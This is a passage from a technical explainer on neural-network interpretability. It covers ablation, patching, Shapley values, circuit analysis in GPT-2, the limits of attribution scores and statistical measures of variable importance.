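A more direct method is to change part of the network and see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component, such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), by replacing its activation with a fixed value. In the small network at (3, 1), setting h1 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0, and setting h2 to 0 changes nothing because it is already 0.

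The fixed value is a baseline, and as with inputs, the result depends on it. Replacing h2 with 0 leaves the output at 2, because h2 is already 0 for this input. Each hidden neuron's average activation over the population is about 0.4, and replacing h2 with this average lowers the output to 1.6. So h2's inactivity raises the output by 0.4 relative to the average baseline.

Ablation can correct mistaken ideas about which components matter. Many researchers had judged a layer of a language model by how much it changes the direction of the vectors passing through it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of the model OLMo barely changed its input, yet removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Later layers amplify the small change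 it makes. A layer's importance also varied with the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and 1% on a programming one.

This amplification is also a problem for direct attribution. A transformer adds each component's output to a running total, so researchers can calculate how much a component contributed directly to the final score. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this calculation misses a component's effects through later layers and is therefore least useful for early layers.

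Activation patching captures both direct and indirect effects, and it compares two specific inputs instead of using a fixed value. The researcher runs the network on an original input and on a contrasting one (the patch input), then runs the original again with one component's activation copied from the patch run:

effect of n = (output with n taken from the patch run) − (original output)

Suppose the original input is (3, 1) and the patch input is (1, 3), where h1 = 0 and h2 = 2. Copying either h1 or h2 alone from the patch input lowers the output from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. Copying both lowers the output to −2, which is the network's output at (1, 3).

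### Estimating patching with one backward pass

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates every component's effect at once by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The estimate is exact in the small network because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. It can fail if later steps are nonlinear. Suppose we put the output through another ReLU and copy in an h2 of 5 from a patch run. The estimated change is a fall of 5, but the output falls only from 2 to 0.

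Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the multiplier that layer-wise relevance propagation would use. In a plain ReLU network with the basic propagation rule, the two are the same, so any improvement must come from other rules or other kinds of layers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) tested it on language models, which have attention and normalisation layers. They compared both estimates with the results of actual patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people's names were swapped. For the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention layers, and users have to choose suitable rules for each kind of model.

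A correlation of 0.956 means that RelP is a good substitute for patching one component at a time, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing several together. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt et al., 2026) used similar modified gradients to find the neurons most likely to help Llama 3.2 translate English words into French. Even among the top 16, increasing some neurons made the right word less likely. The best setting for one neuron also depended on the setting of another in a different layer.

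### Scoring components that work together

Shapley values take such interactions into account by removing components in many different orders and averaging the effects. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks called experts, two of which process each token. The study sampled 1,000 orders for removing the 256 experts and measured performance on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The computation took almost nine days on one processor.

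Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the layer's other seven experts had little effect. Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic scores on school mathematics problems, which they had not used to compute the scores. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert, and removing the 40 highest-scoring experts lowered it to zero.

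One study compared Shapley values with weight size in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a network with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the two were almost uncorrelated unless training had penalised large weights.

Another approach is to learn the scores by gradient descent. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts every component's score at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k and converts the scores to settings between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a setting of 0.7 gets 70% of its activation from its normal computation and 30% from a contrasting prompt. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

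For example, if three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their settings are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. A larger k raises every setting but never changes their order, so a single ranking has to work for both small and large groups of components. In Llama 3.1, the rankings for addition, subtraction and a task about months all placed the same two attention heads high. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, by mixing a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and traced one trained behaviour to about 1% of the weights.

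All these methods take the components as given. Parameter decomposition instead looks for meaningful parts within the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a program that writes each layer's table of weights as a sum of simpler tables. The program also learns to predict which tables are needed for each input, and checks that the output stays the same when it removes random amounts of the others. In the small network, we could separate the weights into h1 from those into h2. The output then stays the same at (3, 1) if we remove the weights into h2, and at (1, 3) if we remove those into h1. The 2025 tests used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

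### From scores to a circuit

To turn scores into an explanation, someone has to work out what the important components compute. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". They traced it to 26 heads, which work in three main steps:

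1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and signal that this name has already appeared. Other heads establish the same fact by a longer route.
2. At the final word, "to", a second group of heads picks up this signal and steers later heads away from "John".
3. A third group, the name movers, also works at "to". These heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

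The researchers tested the connections by path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences with unrelated names. When they changed only what the second group sends to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", as step 2 predicts.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average activation over similar sentences. The score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John" by an average of 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit, so by this measure the circuit accounts for 87% of the behaviour. But the circuit leaves out the layers of ordinary neurons, all of which the test kept running. Comparing "Mary" with "John" also doesn't show why the model expects a name at all.

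This circuit describes how the model handles a family of sentences, whereas an attribution graph traces the steps for a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the neuron layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. Each attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one contributed to the next.

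"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to trace how features inside a model produce its output. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. However, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

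### Whether this answers "why" better than input scores

A list of component scores explains little more than a heatmap does about why a network produced its output. The networks that compute x1 − x2 and the absolute difference have the same heatmap at (3, 1). Setting each hidden neuron to zero also has the same effect in both networks, 2 for h1 and 0 for h2. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what each unit does but not how.

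Patching can distinguish the two networks. If we set the inactive neuron h2 to 2, its value on the input (1, 3), the first network's output falls from 2 to 0 and the second's rises from 2 to 4. The applicant in the earlier example needed to know the direction of this effect before raising their income, but we learn it only if we choose a contrasting input that activates h2.

In the GPT-2 example, a heatmap could show that both names mattered, and perhaps that the second "John" counted against "John". The circuit also shows that the name movers avoid "John" because it is repeated. We can therefore predict that the model will answer "John" if we change the second "John" to "Mary", and which heads we would have to disable to prevent that answer. Because an account like this identifies causes and lets us answer "what if" questions, I think it explains why this input gave this output better than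 input scores do.

The main limitation is that few outputs have such an account. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their tests, like the standard ones in the field, use prompts prepared in pairs and answers one token long. For a long answer with no obvious contrasting prompt, it is unclear what to patch. A clear comparison of inputs may also help an applicant who was refused a loan more than even a correct account of hidden neurons would.

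### Redundant parts and parts with several roles

Ablation, like occlusion, misses components that can substitute for each other. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2, backup heads took over their role, and the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%.

One way to avoid missing redundant components is to remove components in groups, as Shapley values do. If either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. But each also has a value of 0.5 if both are necessary, so Shapley values can't distinguish components that can replace each other from components that only work together. To do that, we have to look at the results for the pair. Dixit and colleagues agree that individual scores can't reveal such dependence and plan to measure interactions between pairs.

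The amount of redundancy also depends on training. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons from a digit classifier reduced its accuracy to 50%. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, accuracy dropped to chance because it depended mostly on a few neurons.

A single unit can also have several roles. Some neurons in the digit classifiers trained without a penalty helped the network recognise some digits but made it worse at recognising others, so one overall score would hide both effects. Researchers therefore often replace neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used such features to study how the small language model Pythia-70M matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance,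 whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

This advantage may not be general. Ernst and colleagues cite later work that found equally small circuits made of ordinary neurons for some behaviours. The features also miss part of the computation, because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues deleted what the features missed in the model's running total (the residual stream), performance collapsed, so some of the mechanism must be in what the features miss.

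### How to measure what a circuit leaves out

Two common measures, faithfulness and completeness, start from the same calculation. If L is some measure of behaviour, such as the preference for "Mary" over "John", then

faithfulness = (L of the circuit alone − L with everything ablated) / (L of the full model − L with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the behaviour. To measure completeness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues remove the circuit and calculate the faithfulness of what remains, which should be close to 0. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if the rest of the network can also produce the behaviour.

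These scores depend on how the researcher ablates the components outside the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation procedure could change the scores a great deal. A score such as 87% therefore applies only to a particular circuit tested in a particular way.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 reduce how strongly the model favours the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can favour it more than the full model does. This affects the main score in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. *Matryoshka Attribution* has the highest score, 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry, but a method whose circuits matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. The high score shows that the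 method finds components that strongly promote the answer, but it doesn't show that its circuits behave like the model.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the score, saying that large circuits dominate it, so even a random ranking earns about 0.25. Their alternative measures how often the circuit prefers the answer the original prompt requires, and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the kind of component.

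A stricter test is to propose a simpler model of the computation and check that it predicts what happens when we swap internal activations between inputs. But Asiaee cites evidence that even a network with random weights can do well on this test if researchers can match the simpler model to the network flexibly enough. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* addresses this by fixing the match in advance, so that each part of the simpler model corresponds to one particular neuron.

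## What attribution scores reveal about a model

People usually read attribution scores to draw conclusions about the network. An applicant whose credit history got a large positive score may conclude that a longer history would raise the output. A doctor who sees a score near zero on an X-ray's watermark may conclude that the network ignores the watermark. Both conclusions are about how the network would respond to a slightly different input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, such conclusions can be no more reliable than a coin flip.

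### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising one feature would raise the output. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature within some distance δ of its current value, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

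- Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever model the rule handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

A perfect rule has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1. For any rule that ignores the scores, the two numbers add up to 1. For example, a coin flip has 0.5 for both, and a rule that always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

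The theorem has three premises. First, the method must be complete and linear. Linearity has a narrow meaning here: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range δ around the input, as a black image usually does. Third, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in any proposed way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these premises, every rule satisfies

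specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can beat random guessing.

### Two networks with the same scores

The proof constructs two models that have equal scores but behave differently near the input. For an example, take the small network that computes x1 − x2 and a second network that computes

2 · ReLU(x1) − 3 · ReLU(x1 − 2) − x2

Both networks output 2 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Each is the sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, so any complete and linear method must give x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1 in both networks. But raising x1 from 3 to 3.5 raises the first network's output to 2.5 and lowers the second's to 1.5.

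A user who sees only the scores 3 and −1 cannot tell which of the two networks produced them. Whatever rule they use, they reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both networks. The specificity is then at most 1 − p and the sensitivity at most p, so the two sum to at most 1.

The general construction likewise fixes the network's behaviour near the input, then adjusts the slope further away to produce the required score. A feature can therefore receive any score, however the network behaves near the input, and a score of zero doesn't show that the network ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

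In both networks, the score of 3 is exactly how much the output changes when x1 goes from 0 to 3. It is a mistake to infer the slope at x1 = 3 from this total change.

### Small changes and simple models

The gradient with respect to x1 is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. However, they choose the range of changes separately for each model in their proof. If we fix the range first, the gradient is also no better than guessing by the same worst-case standard. For example, a network may be flat within 0.01 of the input and steep beyond that, so a gradient of zero doesn't show whether a change of 0.1 would affect the output.

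A worst case may also be rare, so they considered a family of very simple models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. With n = 2, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the score is positive only when a is above some number greater than 2. Since a falls between 0.5 and 2 about 29% of the time, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least that often.

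But the proof relies on the baseline averaging zero, which the stated conditions don't require. A baseline fixed at 0.8 also meets those conditions, and with it the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. This makes sense, because the score is closer to a slope when the baseline is close to the input.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. One task, recourse, was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher average output. The other, finding spurious features, was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

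SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method performed close to random guessing on images.

The recourse result partly reflects the experiment's assumption that raising a feature with a high positive score would raise the output. Even in a linear model, a score's sign flips when the feature is below its baseline value, as happened to x2 in the small network with baseline (2, 2). A user who knew the baseline could correct for this by dividing the score by the feature's value minus the baseline. The flip may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which is each column's average in the tabular data, than with each feature's minimum, which no value falls below. The theorem still holds because it covers every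 rule for reading the scores, but the experiment is weaker evidence that trained networks resemble the worst case.

### Methods that the theorem does not cover

The theorem defines an attribution method as one that computes scores from the model's function, a baseline and an input. Most rules for layer-wise relevance propagation fall outside this definition because their scores also depend on how the network is wired.

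The theorem doesn't apply to the basic propagation rule, which in ReLU networks equals gradient times input and so depends only on the function. If the network has biases, the rule isn't complete. In the second network above, it gives x1 a score of −3 and x2 a score of −1, which add up to −4 although the output is 2. It does distinguish that network from the first one, where x1 scores 3. If the network has no biases, the rule is complete relative to an all-zero baseline, but the class of models is not rich enough for the theorem, because such a network can't change slope along a line from zero.

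Methods that the theorem doesn't cover can still mislead. DeepLIFT's scores also depend on how a network is wired, yet with the baseline (0, 0) they are 3 and −1 for both networks. Several other propagation rules have a more basic flaw. Sixt and colleagues showed that they barely respond to a network's later layers. The proof also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them and leave it to future work.

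Even integrated gradients can fail to be complete in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested the method on OLMoE, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks switches abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the gradient misses these jumps. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically missed the true change in output by 47%. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17%. Nguyen points out that this narrows where the theorem applies. That hardly defends the scores, since they fall outside the theorem by failing to account for part of the computation.

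### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a smaller debt would change the network's estimate can enter a smaller debt.

The number of runs needed depends on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and we want to know whether it moves by 0.01 anywhere as the feature rises by 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. The chance that eleven runs at random points in the range all miss the difference is then at most 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.

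The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when features vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. This is feasible for one watermark, but not for every group of pixels. Attribution scores may still help a user decide which groups to test.

### Randomising the network

A weaker requirement is that the scores depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer backwards, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights are random, it can't show what the trained network learned.

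The plain gradient passed this test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation that included signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the weights are. An analyst who judged the heatmaps by eye could easily mistake a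 random network's explanation for a trained network's.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were now unrelated to the digit's shape.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, produced different scores when the weights were randomized. The outright failures therefore seem to be specific to methods that alter the gradient during backpropagation. But meaningless scores would also pass the test if they changed with the weights.

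### Removing features and retraining

Many benchmarks delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall whichever pixels are deleted. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the lost information.

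The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark deletes the pixels with the highest attribution scores from all training and test images, trains five new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall sharply. On three large image datasets, removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores over those copies.

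However, ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose a loan network uses monthly income and ignores annual income. An accurate explanation gives monthly income a high score, but if we delete that column, a retrained network can switch to annual income without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, so they remove features in stages and look for a sudden drop. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can also be a clue to the class.

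ROAR also seems to reward blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before running the benchmark. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. One reason is that removing a solid block of pixels destroys more information than removing scattered pixels, which a network can fill in from their neighbours. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% after a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

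*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect with its own method, which matched the best methods once its heatmaps were smoother. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. ROAR can still expose a ranking that misses all the useful pixels, but a slightly better ROAR score is weak evidence that one method describes the network better than another.

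### When methods disagree

Disagreement between attribution methods is a problem for users if no benchmark can settle which method is right. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

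They then compared six methods on four datasets, using measures based on what the interviewees cared about, such as whether two methods agree on the top features, their order and their signs. On a table with 7 features, some pairs of methods consistently disagreed strongly, and for a neural network 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on a table with 20 features. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and an estimator of Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

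On tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so neither has to be wrong. This pattern supports part of Sarpong and Commey's defence that methods differ because they make different choices.

Other disagreements are harder to justify. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on language classifiers and argues that some systematically favour certain words or positions, and that this bias varies with the method, the type of model and even the random seed. Correlated features add to the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can have every property that users want, one of which is stability.

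Practitioners have no good way to resolve conflicts between attribution methods. In a follow-up study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that the person didn't know what to do. Heatmaps have also done little to help people predict what a network will do. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites one experiment in which they didn't help at all and another in which they helped only slightly.

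### Tests on language models

Attribution scores are harder to interpret for language models, because each word a model writes becomes an input for predicting the next. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE's answers to 120 questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the total absolute score, and the question received 25%. This does not show that the question hardly mattered. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, the words "Le chien est" help it predict that "noir" comes next, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black".

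When Nguyen gave scores only to the prompt and held the model's own words fixed, the ranking of prompt tokens correlated at just 0.63 with the old one. Explaining the logarithm of a token's probability instead of its raw score also reordered the prompt tokens, with a correlation of 0.57, although both quantities rank the candidates for the next token identically.

The rankings were still useful. They beat random orderings for 91% of the words the model produced when Nguyen deleted tokens in order of score, and for 78% when Nguyen added tokens back in that order. Completeness is a poor guide to whether a ranking is useful, because the error in the scores' total correlated only weakly with whether the ranking passed these tests (−0.26 and −0.22).

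Benchmarks of attribution methods for language models can also be flawed. In a common benchmark, a word's score sets the probability that the test keeps it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that on film reviews random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients only 18, so random scores looked better simply because they kept more of the text. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, and tested Llama and Mistral models. When they kept the high-scoring words and checked whether the output stayed similar, the established methods beat random scores on average, but none was clearly best. But when they removed those words and checked whether the output changed, random scores beat several established methods in both models.

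Some newer methods do better. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 cases in which a language model had failed at tasks such as mathematics and programming. Altering the tokens that AttnLRP scored highest fixed every failure, after 1.7 tokens on average. Altering those chosen by another variant of relevance propagation also fixed every failure, but using the plain gradient to choose them sometimes didn't work. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) built graphs on top of five existing methods and improved on them in all 40 comparisons, which were made by removing sentences from the prompt. Both studies show that scores can locate text that matters to the output, but neither tests whether a score's sign predicts which way the output will move.

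*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling attribution scores faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance, and the altered inputs must be of a kind the model saw in training. Gradients tend to fail the first condition because they describe very small changes and people care about larger ones, while masking tends to fail the second.

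*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model by changing each feature and measuring the effect. The size of a feature's score correlated with the size of the effect at 0.26 to 0.28, but the score's sign did not predict the effect's direction. The raw weights of a linear classifier did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, which may explain why the sign of the score did not predict the direction.

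## Variable importance in statistics

An economist who asks which variables matter for default among borrowers in general needs a measure of variable importance. Statisticians have invented many such measures, which often disagree. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Two standard measures put temperature, season and humidity among the six most important features but rank them differently.

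Most of the disagreement between importance scores comes from two choices. A score can describe one trained model or the best possible predictor, and it can measure how much a variable helps prediction alone or how much it adds once the other variables are known. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may want to know which are associated with the disease, whether the best prediction requires a particular one, or whether a few others could replace it. Each question requires a different importance score.

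The two-variable example shows how much the answers differ. In it, Y = S, X1 = S + D and X2 = D, where S and D are independent with a variance of 1. The network's output, x1 − x2, equals Y. All errors below are average squared errors. Guessing 0 for every case has an error of 1, so lowering the error by 0.5 means explaining half of the outcome's variance.

### What a variable tells us alone

The simplest measure is the share of the outcome's variance that a variable explains without any help. Under squared error, the best prediction from Xj alone is E[Y | Xj], the average outcome among cases with the same value of Xj. The share is then

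1 − E(Y − E[Y | Xj])² / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xj]) / Var(Y)

The left side is the R² used in regression, and the right side is the first-order Sobol index from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs contribute to the variation in its output.

The best prediction from X1 is X1/2, as before. Its error is S − (S + D)/2 = (S − D)/2, which has an average square of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so X1 explains half of the variance and scores 0.5. X2 is independent of Y, so it explains nothing and scores 0.

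*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar measures for a trained model. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of the model's average output given the feature, which is about 0.71 for X1 and 0 for X2.

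Measures that score each variable on its own miss variables that matter only in combination. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, two fair coins land independently, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them shows heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the outcome, so each coin scores 0, but the two together determine it.

### What a variable adds to the others

A regression coefficient is the change in the prediction when one variable rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The coefficients in the example are 1 and −1. A coefficient also depends on the variable's units. If a bank records debt in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, debt's coefficient becomes 1,000 times larger, although debt is no more important.

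Leave one covariate out (LOCO) avoids this problem by measuring prediction error. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) credits it to Lei and co-authors in 2018. The analyst trains one model with all the variables and another without Xj, then compares their errors on new cases. If both models are the best possible ones, the result is

LOCO importance of Xj = E(Y − E[Y | others])² − E(Y − E[Y | all])²

With both variables, the error is 0. Without X1, the best prediction is always 0 and the error is 1. Without X2, the best prediction is X1/2 and the error is 0.5. The LOCO importances are therefore 1 and 0.5.

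*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) points out that, under squared error, this quantity is the total Sobol index before dividing by the variance of Y. It is the variance that remains in the best prediction once we fix the other variables. When the inputs are independent, the gap between a variable's total and first-order indices measures its interactions with other variables. Here the gap is 0.5 for both variables, but it comes entirely from their correlation, since x1 − x2 contains no interaction.

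Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, extend the same idea to any measure of how well a function predicts. If V(f, P) is the predictiveness of function f in a population with distribution P, the importance of a variable or group of variables s is

ψ(s) = V(f₀, P) − V(f₀₋ₛ, P)

Here f₀ is the function with the highest predictiveness among all functions of the variables, and f₀₋ₛ is the best among those that ignore s. The importance can't be negative, because f₀ is chosen from a set that includes every function that ignores s. With R² as the measure, the scores are again 1 and 0.5. The two variables as a group also score 1, which is less than 1.5, the sum of their separate scores.

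For yes-or-no outcomes, V can be the proportion of correct predictions. Suppose we want to predict only whether Y is positive. Predictions from both variables are always correct, those from X1 alone are correct 75% of the time, and those from X2 alone 50%, so the importance is 0.5 for X1 and 0.25 for X2.

The choice of V can determine whether a variable has any importance. Suppose half of all borrowers have a 5% risk of default, the other half have a 20% risk, and one variable shows which half a borrower belongs to. The most accurate guess for every borrower is "will repay" whether or not we know the variable, so its importance for accuracy is zero. With R², its importance is about 0.05. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would care a great deal about this variable. Squared error also assigns zero importance to some informative variables, namely those that change how widely outcomes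 vary but not their average.

A variable's importance also depends on which other variables are included. If someone added a column that recorded S directly, the LOCO importances of X1 and X2 would both fall to zero.

### Shuffling a variable in a trained model

Refitting a large network without each variable in turn is expensive. Leo Breiman's permutation importance, which he introduced for random forests in 2001, needs only one trained model. The analyst shuffles one variable's values across cases and measures how much the error rises:

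permutation importance of Xj = E(Y − f(X with Xj shuffled))² − E(Y − f(X))²

Shuffling X1 replaces S + D with S′ + D′ from another case. The network then outputs S′ + D′ − D, which misses Y by S − S′ − D′ + D. These four independent terms each have a variance of 1, so the error rises from 0 to 4. If we shuffle X2 instead, the network outputs S + D − D′, which misses Y by D′ − D, and the error rises to 2. The permutation importances of X1 and X2 are therefore 4 and 2.

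The outcome's variance is only 1, so these scores can't be shares of it. Shuffling gives the network a wrong value for a variable rather than just removing information about it, so the prediction can be worse than a guess. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance, so X1 scores higher than X2 only because it varies more.

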